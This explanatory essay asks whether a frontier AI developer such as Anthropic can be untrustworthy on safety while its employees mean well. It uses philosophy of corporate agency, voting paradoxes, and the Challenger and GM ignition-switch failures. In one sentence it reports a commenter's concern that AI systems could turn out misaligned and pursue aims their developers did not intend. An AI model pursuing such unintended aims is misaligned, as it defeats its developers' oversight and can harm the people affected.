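# Can an AI company be untrustworthy on safety when its employees mean well?

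## What does it mean to call a company, rather than its people, untrustworthy?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of their chief executives have said that the technology could do catastrophic harm. Much of the protection against that harm depends on what the companies commit to do themselves, often in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. For example, a developer might commit to tightening its security and restricting access before release if tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Outsiders see little of the testing, so they have to decide how far to trust what a company says. Many start by considering its people, who are often thoughtful, worried about the risks and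 well-intentioned, meaning they sincerely want the outcome to be safe.

In November 2025, people disputed that habit in an online argument about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A critic published a list of promises that, in the critic's view, the company's leaders had dropped and laws that they had lobbied to weaken, and concluded that the company was untrustworthy. An Anthropic employee replied that non-public information pointed in a very different direction. Commenters also argued about the word itself. One thought it "a type error" to speak of trusting or distrusting Anthropic at all, because Anthropic consists of executives, employees, board members, contractors and investors, who all have some influence over different things the company does. Another agreed that predicting a company requires breaking it down into its factions, but thought it could still be called trustworthy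 or untrustworthy, because it makes decisions and outsiders either can or can't count on it to do what it says. A third found "untrustworthy" too vague to agree or disagree with without knowing whether the comparison was with other AI companies, companies in general, or people in general.

Part of the quarrel comes from running together three different claims:

- The company is untrustworthy: its undertakings are a poor guide to its conduct, meaning its launches, disclosures and lobbying, and the commitments it keeps or drops.
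- Its leaders are untrustworthy: particular people at the top say things they do not believe, or make promises they do not intend to keep.
- Its staff are untrustworthy: the people who do the work do not care about safety, or would hide a problem if they found one.

None of these implies either of the others. An honest chief executive can make a promise and then lose a board vote, leave, or need money from an investor who wants something else. A chief executive who is willing to break promises may still keep them because the board would dismiss anyone who didn't. Similarly, when a country breaks a treaty, it doesn't follow that its citizens are liars. One participant in the dispute thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's leaders were deceiving their staff in any coordinated way. He or she suspected that the leaders meant well but held biased beliefs, reported events in a self-serving way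 without noticing it, and ran an organisation too big for anyone to keep track of everything. If so, the leaders are sincere, but the company's word may still be unreliable.

We can also judge the company without knowing what anyone intended. Suppose a chief executive leaves an investor with the firm impression that the company will not do something, and two years later it does. The investor may have read too much into a loose remark, or the executive may have spoken carelessly, changed course without telling anyone, chosen vague words because they would reassure, or lied. We would judge the executive differently in each case, but the cases mostly give the investor the same reason to put less weight on the next assurance.

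### Trust and reliance

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), the philosopher Katherine Hawley distinguishes two senses in which a group can be reliable. She can rely on her students to bring their textbooks to class because enough of them will each bring their own. In other cases the group acts as a whole, and its actions aren't related so simply to what each member does. A company acts as a whole when it publishes a safety framework or ships a model in breach of one, so we can't tell whether it will do so again just by counting its honest employees.

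Still, the phrase "type error" reflects a serious worry that trust may be the wrong attitude to take towards anything but a person. Annette Baier, whose 1986 article on trust shaped the later philosophical debate, tied trust to the possibility of betrayal. If a camper relies on a tent to stay dry and it leaks, it makes no sense to resent the tent, though it may make sense to resent the friend who promised to mend it. *On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust* (Pouryousefi and Tallant, 2025) sorts the main theories by what they add to reliance. Baier's tradition adds goodwill, so the person I trust must act out of some regard for me. Hawley adds commitment, so trusting people to do something means believing they have committed to it and relying on them to follow through. A third tradition adds a stance in which I treat the other as a person who could let me down and whom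 I could then rightly blame.

Companies cause trouble for all of these theories because it is unclear whether a firm can be blamed. Volkswagen misled the public about the emissions of its cars, and its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned. Pouryousefi and Tallant ask whether the public's anger should be directed at individuals like him, at Volkswagen, or at both. They reason that if nobody can sensibly blame a firm, then it is not a moral agent, and nobody can trust it in the full sense either. They think philosophers have not yet produced a complete account of trust in firms, but they see promise in the literature on whether a company can form its own judgements.

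Hawley examines what we would lose by giving up the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability for groups. She thinks it is worth keeping for individuals, since we admire trustworthiness and try to teach it to our children, while mere reliability is only useful. For groups, she argues that talk of reliability can explain and justify most of what we do. She does not deny that groups could turn out to be trustworthy in the richer sense, but she thinks a theory of groups does not have to make room for it. Bennett, in *Trusting groups* (2023), concedes that her arguments shift the burden of proof to her opponents, and he tries to meet it. On his account, trust is reliance based on a favourable judgement of the other party's commitments and its capacity to act on them, and he thinks we can judge groups in those terms too.

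This disagreement matters less than one might expect to someone deciding whether to believe a frontier developer. The idea of goodwill fits organisations poorly, and Baier herself doubted that her account could easily cover them, but the idea of commitment fits them well. A safety framework is a written commitment that a company makes to the public in its own name, and the same facts would show a breach whether one called it betrayal or unreliability. The type-error objection therefore has real force against people who expect a company to care about them, but much less against people who only want to know whether the company will do what it said.

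### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, and that is why a sensible employee will not risk bringing any.

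According to Mayer and colleagues, someone's trustworthiness depends on their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trusting party believes the other wants to do them good. Integrity is adherence to principles the trusting party finds acceptable.

The model of trust as ability, integrity and benevolence was built for one individual trusting another, so it needs some adapting to fit a company. A frontier developer's ability includes whether its tests would catch a dangerous capability, whether its security would stop a thief from copying an AI model, and whether an engineer's warning reaches someone who can halt a launch. Its integrity depends on whether it follows its published rules even when they are inconvenient. Benevolence is harder to adapt, and researchers who apply the model to whole organisations have given it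 much less attention than the other two.

If every employee of a company sincerely wants a safe outcome, each of them has benevolence, but they may still lack ability or integrity. A well-meaning evaluator can easily write a test that misses the capability it was meant to detect. Sincerity may even weaken integrity, because people who care intensely about an outcome can be more willing than cynics to set a rule aside. They can tell themselves that, in this one case, the rule stands in the way of the good that the company exists to do.

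The benevolence also belongs to the employees as individuals. It can affect what the company does only if they have a way to influence decisions, such as a reporting line, a vote or a veto. If the company's procedures let a few executives with a revenue target set the launch date, everyone else's goodwill may have no effect on the decision.

A company can also be more trustworthy than the people in it. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer is safer than either of the clerks who sign, and the clerks don't have to be exceptionally honest. Mayer and colleagues would not count a person's good behaviour as evidence of trust if the person behaved well only because someone else had the power to punish them. But a board that can remove the chief executive is an outside control on the chief executive and still part of the company. Arrangements that would express distrust of a person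 can therefore help make the company trustworthy.

### A working definition

A company is trustworthy on safety if it is likely to keep its safety commitments, and report truthfully on them, when it would lose something by doing so. The claim that a company is trustworthy is incomplete until someone specifies the task, what the company would lose, and whom it is being compared with.

Even in everyday life, we need to name a task when we say whether someone is reliable. Hawley relies on her dog to behave sensibly in public but not to stay off the furniture. Similarly, a developer might be dependable about running the tests it promised before each launch but undependable in what its lobbyists tell legislators. A single grade that averages the two would mislead both legislators and customers.

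Honest behavior is weak evidence of trustworthiness when a person or company gives up little by being honest. In 1751, David Hume described a "sensible knave" who usually deals honestly because he benefits from a good reputation, but cheats when he would gain more by it and nobody will find out. Until then, his record looks just like an honest person's. Similarly, a company that promises to delay a launch until tests are finished loses almost nothing by keeping its promise while no rival is close, but loses a great deal when a rival is about to release something better. Its record of kept promises is good evidence that it will keep others that require sacrifices up to roughly the largest it has made so far, and weaker evidence beyond that.

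The choice of comparison class is the most contentious of the three. Many defences of Anthropic use the obvious class, other AI companies. *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, an essay on Substack, objects that if four companies were each trying to open a portal to let superior beings into our world, nobody would judge whether one of them was reasonable by comparing it with the average of the four. This is a good objection, but comparing developers is still useful to engineers who have already decided to work for a frontier developer and customers who must buy from one, because they need to know which is the most dependable. A legislator deciding whether to accept voluntary promises in place of binding rules needs a class that matches the hazard, because the developer that compares best with its rivals could still fall short of that standard. Financial auditing and other safety-critical industries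 are better candidates, since a firm in those fields can lose its business by losing its reputation for care.

Under this definition, a company can change its mind without being untrustworthy. The facts about AI change quickly, and some early promises will turn out to be badly designed. A company that tells people it is withdrawing a promise it made to them, and explains why before acting against it, treats them very differently from one that deletes the promise without telling them. Frequent withdrawals still count somewhat against a company, even when it announces them, because people can't rely much on promises that last only until they become inconvenient.

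A trustworthy company can still be wrong about the risks. The commenter who made the type-error objection worried less that Anthropic's leaders were dishonest than that they were too relaxed about the chance that AI systems will turn out badly misaligned, that is, pursue aims their developers did not intend. The leaders might then go ahead in good faith with more powerful models on ambiguous evidence. A company like that could keep every promise in its framework and still do something disastrous if those promises were too weak. Whether a developer will keep its promises is therefore a separate question from whether those promises are adequate.

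### When evidence fits both hypotheses

Outsiders rarely get proof of trustworthiness in either direction. They get scraps of evidence, and the usual tool for weighing a scrap is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Write T for "the company is trustworthy on this task, at this cost, by this standard" and E for the evidence. Then

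likelihood ratio = P(E given T) ÷ P(E given not-T)

and the odds on T after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. At 1 the odds stay where they were, however impressive the evidence may feel.

Suppose you are buying a used car, and the dealer tells you that the previous owner looked after it well. If 95 in 100 honest dealers with sound cars would say this, and so would 95 in 100 dishonest dealers with bad ones, the ratio is 1 and you have learned nothing about which kind of dealer this is. You then ask to have your own mechanic examine the car overnight, and the dealer agrees. If 90 in 100 honest dealers would agree but only 30 in 100 dishonest ones, the ratio is 3, so even odds that the dealer is honest become three to one, or a probability of 75%. The numbers are invented, but the contrast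 does not depend on them. The dealer's agreement is informative because a dishonest dealer has something to lose from an inspection.

A developer's declaration that it takes safety seriously is close to the dealer's first remark, since almost any developer would make it. It is less clear how much the visible sincerity of its staff should count as evidence. That depends on whom a trustworthy company would hire and keep, and on whether an untrustworthy one would have reasons to hire and keep the same people.

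Likelihood ratios also multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the hypothesis. If ten employees each tell a friend that a controversial decision had a good explanation, but all ten heard the explanation from the same executive at the same meeting, the ten friends together have little more than one piece of evidence.

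## Can a company decide something that most of its members reject?

If an engineer at a frontier developer copies a model onto a drive and gives it to a friend, we say that an employee leaked it. If the engineer puts the model online after the launch committee approves the release, we say that the company released it. The engineer does almost the same thing in both cases, so something other than the engineer's action must make the release the company's act.

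In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French described what he called the corporate internal decision structure. It consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who has authority over what, and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own, for instance because the right committee took it for reasons that fit company policy. French argued that when people act in their posts and follow those rules, their separate acts become a corporate act, and the company's reason for it may differ from theirs. One committee member may vote to launch a model to please her manager and another because he is tired of the argument, while the company launches it because its policy is to release models that pass its tests. French concluded that a company, unlike a crowd, can bear moral responsibility as a whole.

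Critics objected that the official structure often fails to describe how companies decide. Two executives may settle a launch date in private, and the committee may approve it because nobody wants to reopen the matter. French's defenders could count such habits as part of the structure, but then an outsider can't learn the structure by reading company policies. Whoever is right, this is a practical problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a developer, because a safety framework describes the official process for approving a launch, which may differ from the real one.

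### Three reviewers and a launch

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that a company's judgement can't always be simply what most of its decision-makers think. French's account had left open that it could be. List and Pettit study group agents, which are organisations whose procedures let them form judgements and act on them in their own name. Much of their case rests on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

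Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a developer can safely launch a model. They all agree that the launch is safe only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards hold. They disagree about whether those conditions are met:

| Reviewer | The tests were adequate | The safeguards hold | The launch is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
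| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The same honest opinions can lead to either decision, depending on how the company has its reviewers vote. In premise-based voting, the reviewers vote on each condition separately. Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the company launches the model. In conclusion-based voting, the reviewers vote once, on whether the launch is safe. That vote fails by two to one, so the company holds the model back.

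Suppose there is a third condition, that the company's security would stop a thief from copying the model, and A doubts it while B and C accept it. Each reviewer now doubts one condition, so all three think the launch is unsafe. But every condition passes by two votes to one, so a company using premise-based voting would launch anyway.

Conclusion-based voting avoids that result but makes the decision harder to explain. In the two-condition case, B and C agree to hold the model back for different reasons. If the engineers ask what to fix, the committee can't give a majority answer, because most members think the tests were fine and most think the safeguards are fine.

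The choice of rule also affects how often the committee errs. If each reviewer independently judges each of two conditions correctly 80% of the time, and exactly one condition fails, a premise-based committee will wrongly launch about 9% of the time and a conclusion-based committee about 7%. If both conditions hold, the premise-based committee will wrongly hold the model back about 20% of the time and the conclusion-based one about 30%. The 80% is invented, and real reviewers often make the same mistakes as each other. Still, whoever chooses the voting rule affects how cautious the company will be, perhaps without realising it.

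A cleverer voting rule won't remove the difficulty. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule can do all of the following for logically connected questions like these:

- accept any consistent set of opinions the members might hold;
- count every member equally;
- settle each question by the same method, using only the votes on that question;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

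Premise-based voting keeps a company's decisions consistent because members vote only on the other questions, and the launch decision follows from the results. Letting the chief executive decide everything is also consistent, but members no longer have equal votes.

Pettit argues that an organisation faces this problem whenever it makes related decisions over time. Suppose the company announces in March that its tests were adequate and in April that its safeguards hold, each after a vote of two to one. In May it must decide whether to launch. It can launch, as its published judgements imply it should, and override two of its three reviewers, or it can follow those two and contradict what it has published. An organisation that wants others to be able to deal with it must sometimes put its past judgements ahead of its members' present ones.

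A company's ability to act against the wishes of most of its members can also make it safer. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a certain kind of model until it improves its security, but nearly everyone at the company wants to launch before then. If the company keeps its promise, it does something that most of its members reject. A company that always did what most of its staff currently wanted could not be relied on to keep such a promise.

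The example is limited evidence about real firms. It doesn't show how often companies end up in this position, and many launches depend on one executive's decision. Reviewers also talk to each other, and may notice the inconsistency and reconsider. They can also vote tactically: if B wants to stop the launch, B can vote against the tests as well as the safeguards, which changes the premise-based result. The example also doesn't show that launching would be a mistake. If the tests were adequate and the safeguards hold, B and C were each wrong about one thing, and premise-based voting gave the right answer.

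Departmental sign-off is probably the closest a large company comes to this. One team certifies the tests, another certifies the safeguards, and the launch goes ahead once both forms are in. Perhaps nobody asks the staff whether the launch as a whole is safe. If most of them turn out to have had doubts, it doesn't follow that anyone lied on a form. This is only one way well-meaning people can produce unsafe conduct, but it is an unusually clear example because nobody has to be careless, frightened or greedy.

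### Who is to blame if the launch goes badly?

Many philosophers accept all of this and still deny that a company can be to blame. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains, the dispute goes back to methodological individualism, the view that facts about individual people can in principle explain every social phenomenon. If the individualists are right, facts about three reviewers, the person who wrote the voting rule and the engineer who released the model would fully explain the launch, and there would be no further agent to blame.

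Manuel Velasquez, in a 2003 article, and David Rönnegard, in later work, are among the best-known sceptics, who hold that only people can form intentions and bear blame. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, sum up the sceptics' case as the view that the only morally relevant choices are those of the people who designed the procedure and the people who accepted its results. When a customer says that an airline is "toxic", a sceptic can treat the airline's name as shorthand for its individual employees.

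This argument is somewhat persuasive in the launch example. Someone chose premise-based voting. B and C knew that their objections had not stopped the launch, and they could have gone to the board. If everyone blames "the company", these people may never have to explain themselves.

Pettit replied in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces significant choices, can recognise the relative value of its options, and can choose on the basis of those values. He thinks organisations such as businesses, universities and churches routinely meet these conditions. He also denies that blaming the members makes blaming the organisation redundant, because the members may have excuses that the organisation lacks. Reviewer B can truthfully say, "I voted that the safeguards would fail." C can say the same about the tests, and the engineer can say that the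 committee had approved the launch. The company has none of these excuses, since it had both warnings and kept the rule that let them cancel out.

Pettit's argument works best when the rule is old, its author has left, and nobody had any reason to think about it. The individualist could reply that sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm, as with an earthquake. To show that the company is to blame when no individual is, Pettit needs his claim that the company itself can recognise what matters and respond to it. His argument therefore depends on whether a procedure that takes in and weighs reasons does this itself, or whether only the people operating it do.

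### Guilt without feelings

Another objection is that even if companies can make decisions, blaming them is pointless because they can't feel anything. Amy Sepinwall argues that we blame people partly to make them feel guilty, since the discomfort leads them to change. David Shoemaker makes a similar argument about remorse, which he thinks has to hurt. When someone who wronged you is visibly pained by seeing what they did from your side, you have some reason to believe their apology, but a company's apology gives you no such reason.

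Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess answered this kind of objection in 2017 by asking what conscious experience does for a person. In Pouryousefi and Tallant's account of their view, experience brings together information from different sources, such as the senses, and helps to coordinate a response. Björnsson and Hess think a company can do both without experience, by circulating information through its governance and acting on its prior commitments. The corporate equivalent of guilt would then be a state that does for a company what guilt does for a person. For example, a developer discovers that it released a model in breach of its framework. It records the breach as a wrong, tells the people affected, pays for the damage and changes its launch process, and it would have done so even if nobody outside could have found out.

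Morrison and colleagues add that we can't be certain of another person's sincerity either. We rely on credible signals from people, and a company can send those too, by making amends and binding itself to change. This seems a good reply to Shoemaker's worry about sincerity, but a weaker one to Sepinwall. If blame is partly meant to hurt, a revised launch process can't replace that hurt.

Rozeboom's *Corporate Moral Credit* asks a related question, whether a company can deserve credit for doing the right thing. He discusses Salesforce, a software company that responded to the Black Lives Matter movement with promises that included spending $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. A cynic might agree that this was right but suspect that Salesforce was only protecting itself from angry customers and staff. Rozeboom thinks credit requires goodwill, which means taking the people affected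 into account directly, for their own sake. He argues a company can do this through its decision procedures, without having feelings, though he doesn't say how many companies do.

His argument partly explains what it would mean for a company to be benevolent. Suppose a developer's launch committee has to consider harm to outsiders whether or not it would affect sales. The committee would keep doing so even when the harm was hidden and sales were good. If another committee considers harm to outsiders only because it threatens the brand, an outsider should expect it to stop doing so when the brand is safe.

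### Can the company answer back?

Morrison and colleagues think the debate about whether companies have minds of their own has reached a stalemate, and they start instead from how people deal with companies. In April 2017, the physician David Dao suffered serious injuries when officers forcibly removed him from a United Airlines flight. United first tried to blame Dao, which made people much angrier. They treated United as something that owed them an answer and had given a bad one.

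On this view, a company is a moral agent if it can answer properly when someone addresses it with blame. Morrison and colleagues set three conditions:

- People must be able to hold attitudes such as resentment towards the company itself.
- They must be able to start a dialogue by expressing those attitudes to it. Everyone, or a representative of theirs, needs access to some forum, and the company needs a formal process for considering what people say there. Hiring someone to read complaints isn't enough if the complaints never reach those who govern the company.
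- The company must be able to recognise other people's moral authority. It has to give weight to a complaint because of who is making it, think the matter through from that person's side, and then either justify itself or admit fault, make amends and change.

They don't claim that any actual company meets all three conditions. But one could look for signs of them at an AI developer, such as whether an employee's safety complaint reaches the board and whether the company's lawyers require it to deny every fault.

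The paper's own example shows an awkward consequence. ImpactCo is an imagined charity that runs good schools in poor countries and has a strong culture of protecting its ability to continue. It learns that a member of staff has sexually abused children, calculates that the truth would probably stay hidden, and covers up the crime for the sake of its mission. Because ImpactCo can see the victims only as a threat to its work, it fails the condition on moral authority and is not a moral agent. This means that ImpactCo itself escapes blame because it is so bad at listening to the people it harms. Many readers will find that hard to accept, but whether or not ImpactCo is to blame, nobody should rely on it to report another crime.

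### Predicting a broken promise

Even if Velasquez and Rönnegard are right that no company has ever intended anything or deserved blame, a customer can still ask whether a developer will keep its promise to test each model before release. She would look at who can approve a launch, what they stand to gain, whether anyone can stop them, and what happened at the last launch. She might conclude that the people in those posts, working under those rules, will probably release a model without testing it. Because this conclusion is about people and procedures, an individualist can accept it and can consistently call the company untrustworthy while denying that it is a moral agent.

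She may also find it useful to talk as if the company had beliefs and aims. Pouryousefi and Tallant describe an approach, which they associate with List and Pettit among others, under which such talk is reasonable when it explains a firm's behaviour well and predicts it correctly. They don't settle whether corporate agency is feasible, but they recommend a modest version of it as a starting point, partly because it fits how people already behave. Surveys have found, for example, that people's trust in banks differs considerably from their trust in bankers. This suggests that the public already judges organisations separately from the people who work in them, though it doesn't show that a bank is a moral agent.

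Judging a company separately from its employees is more useful for some companies than for others. When the small Colorado bakery Masterpiece Cakeshop refused to sell wedding cakes to same-sex couples, most of the public's anger seems to have gone to its owner, Jack Phillips. That was sensible, because his views were enough to predict what the bakery would do next. Morrison and colleagues expect people to blame the company itself when it is large and visible and has procedures that outlast its staff. These features also make it harder to predict what a company will do from its employees' characters. A large company that one person firmly controls may be more like the bakery.

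How much blame people deserve for a failure is also a separate question from whether their company is likely to repeat it. Suppose a developer breaks a promise because an executive lied to the board, and the board finds out and dismisses him. He deserves a great deal of blame, but his dismissal is a reason to expect better of the company next time. Now suppose the three reviewers approve a harmful model through premise-based voting. They all voted honestly, and perhaps nobody deserves much blame, but the same thing can happen at the next launch if the company keeps the rule. A procedure that excuses the people involved can therefore be a reason to trust the company less, if it is still in place.

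Blame still matters for deciding who should apologise, who should pay and whom to punish, and courts have their own rules for attributing knowledge and intent to a firm. How a company responds to blame is also useful evidence about what it will do next. French later proposed a principle of responsive adjustment, under which others may reasonably treat a harmful act as intentional if the company learns of the harm and doesn't change. A sceptic about corporate intentions can reject that conclusion and still use the company's response to predict its behaviour. Before the first bad launch, the reviewers' voting rule may have been an oversight. If the company understands what went wrong and keeps the rule anyway, outsiders should expect it to launch over its reviewers' objections again.

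## How do well-meaning people produce unsafe conduct?

The three reviewers went wrong because a voting rule cancelled out their doubts. Most real disasters have more complicated causes. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had argued against the launch the night before. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars whose engines could cut out on the road, although its test drivers had reported the fault before the cars went on sale. Investigators have studied both cases closely, and their findings cover most of the ways people who want to avoid harm can cause it together.

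### Accepting a little more each time

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were made of segments joined end to end. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup for the first. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, traced how people came to accept a joint that did not work as designed.

In 1977, a test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly, though its designers had expected it to close. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not expect this to cause serious trouble, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, did. John Miller, who ran the branch responsible for the rocket motor, wrote to his superior in January 1979 that Thiokol's position on the joint was "completely unacceptable", and the Commission found no reply.

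On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the O-rings. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings, but the shuttle came home safely. As more damage appeared on later flights, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. Engineers also kept looking for remedies, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that these reassured people because the shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work. In December 1982, Marshall conceded that the second ring was not a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a second ring had been damaged too, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row.

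The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions for about ten years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2016, first published in 1996), she calls the pattern normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because earlier instances did no harm. Something happens that the design rules out. People investigate and find a reason to think the system can survive it. When it does, they come to expect the problem and compare the next instance with the last one instead of with the original design, though they may do honest work at every step.

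Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers at each launch accept an anomaly 10% worse than the last. After ten such steps, they are accepting an anomaly about 2.6 times as bad as the original (1.1^10). The reviewers at the tenth step have approved something only slightly worse than what flew last time, and they would have to look up the first review to see how far the tolerance had moved.

The O-ring damage did not grow this smoothly. The erosion found in 1981 remained the deepest on any first ring in that type of joint. But people became prepared to fly with more problems. They accepted a burned ring, then a joint without a dependable backup, then a constraint that one manager routinely waived. An outsider looking for the same pattern at a company should therefore look at the history of its limits. A company that usually revises a limit soon after exceeding it, or grants so many exceptions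 that nobody remembers the rule, may be normalising deviance. A limit can also move for good reasons, so it matters whether the new evidence came from a test of the danger or only from the lack of an accident so far.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall to the low 20s Fahrenheit (about −6°C). Cold stiffens rubber, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the O-rings would seal too slowly. During the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past one of them.

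That evening, 34 engineers and managers from Marshall and Thiokol held a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged his reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, answered that the cold launch had left much more soot, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

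Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, its most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again, with photographs and a sketch of the joint, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Three managers voted to launch. Lund hesitated, then joined them. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

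Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that the booster was ready to fly. That evening, he said, the engineers found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't prove that either. Under the usual burden of proof, the same thin evidence would have been enough to stop the launch. Because the burden had changed, the decision could be reversed without anyone changing their mind about the O-rings.

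The people with final authority never heard about the argument. NASA's launch decisions passed through four levels: contractors such as Thiokol, project managers such as Mulloy, the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and headquarters. After the call, Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich about other matters, including the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were an issue for his own level and that they had resolved it. At five the next morning, the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but everyone now agreed. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch almost unanimously.

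Safety concerns can fail to reach executives without anyone lying or hiding anything. A manager hears both sides, makes up his mind and passes up the conclusion without the doubts. His boss does the same. By the time a two-hour argument reaches the people with the most power to stop, it has become one sentence that leaves out the reasons for stopping. Vaughan calls the general problem structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides up work and information keeps people from understanding what is going on. The readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight filled several inches of paper, but the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in them. When executives are repeatedly surprised by something their engineers have discussed for years, bad news probably isn't reaching them.

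### Did the managers knowingly break the rules?

The Commission blamed both NASA's procedures and particular managers. It concluded that the people who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Commission criticised Marshall and Mulloy especially harshly and said elementary rules were ignored under "unrelenting pressure" for more flights. The public came to remember Challenger as a case of managers who knew the danger and overruled their engineers to keep to a schedule.

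Vaughan disputes that story. In her account, the managers were mostly following NASA's rules, and they had spent years honestly persuading themselves and each other that the joint was an acceptable risk. She accepts that NASA was under pressure to fly, but argues that the pressure had shaped what people there considered normal, so they didn't experience the decision as a choice between keeping the schedule and protecting seven lives.

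Some of the testimony to the Commission supports her. NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy could truthfully say that he had not broken one. Even Boisjoly, who fought hardest to stop the launch, testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly under normal conditions despite the damage to the rings. It is also hard to see what a manager would have gained by launching if he expected the joint to fail.

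Other testimony fits her account less well. Mulloy said he had told everyone about the O-ring problem, and the Commission was disturbed to find no sign of this in the reviews for that flight. While Thiokol's managers were talking privately, Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions for which the motor was qualified. After hearing that, they can hardly be described as unaware that they were taking a risk. Vaughan's explanation seems most convincing for the years before the launch and less complete for the final night, when the managers received a direct warning and chose to argue against it.

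If a few reckless managers were mainly to blame for the Challenger disaster, NASA could have solved the problem by replacing them, but if Vaughan is right, their replacements would have inherited the same habits and reporting lines. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and Vaughan found a similar decision-making process behind it. She would have predicted this, though one repetition doesn't prove her case.

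### A switch that nobody owned

Many people at General Motors knew about the problem, but no one was required to solve it. In 1980, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this kind of situation the problem of "many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Each person does one part of the work and assumes that someone else is looking after the whole, as with departmental sign-off.

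In 2002, GM engineer Ray DeGiorgio approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A pothole or a bump from the driver's knee could knock the key out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM's board later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken so long to act. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and, according to Fortune (2014), couldn't find anyone besides DeGiorgio who had known that the switch fell short of GM's specification.

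Many people knew that the cars stalled, though. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes how GM responded. In February 2005, before its committees had met to consider a solution, GM sent a notice to its dealers but not to the public. The notice suggested that dealers advise customers to remove unnecessary items from their key chains. By March, engineers had proposals ready for two committees. Their presentation to one listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

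Valukas found that GM's ignition switch problem passed through an "astonishing number of committees", as NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes him, and he struggled to identify anyone who had made a decision. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes his summary: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." Employees had names for this behavior, which The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves and does nothing. The "GM salute" is crossed arms with the fingers pointing at other people.

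The delay continued for years. Valukas (2014) told senators in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that DeGiorgio had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing its part number, so GM's investigators couldn't understand why newer cars with supposedly identical switches had such different accident records. People outside GM connected the switch with the airbag failures as early as 2007. In 2011, GM's outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for doing nothing. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and compared them, which nobody at GM had done. GM took another ten months to announce a recall. Jennings and Trautman report that more than 100 deaths had been attributed to the switch by the summer of 2015.

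One can look for this problem by asking who can order a recall or stop a launch, and who would be accountable for not doing so. If the answer is a list of committees, the company may have no one who will act.

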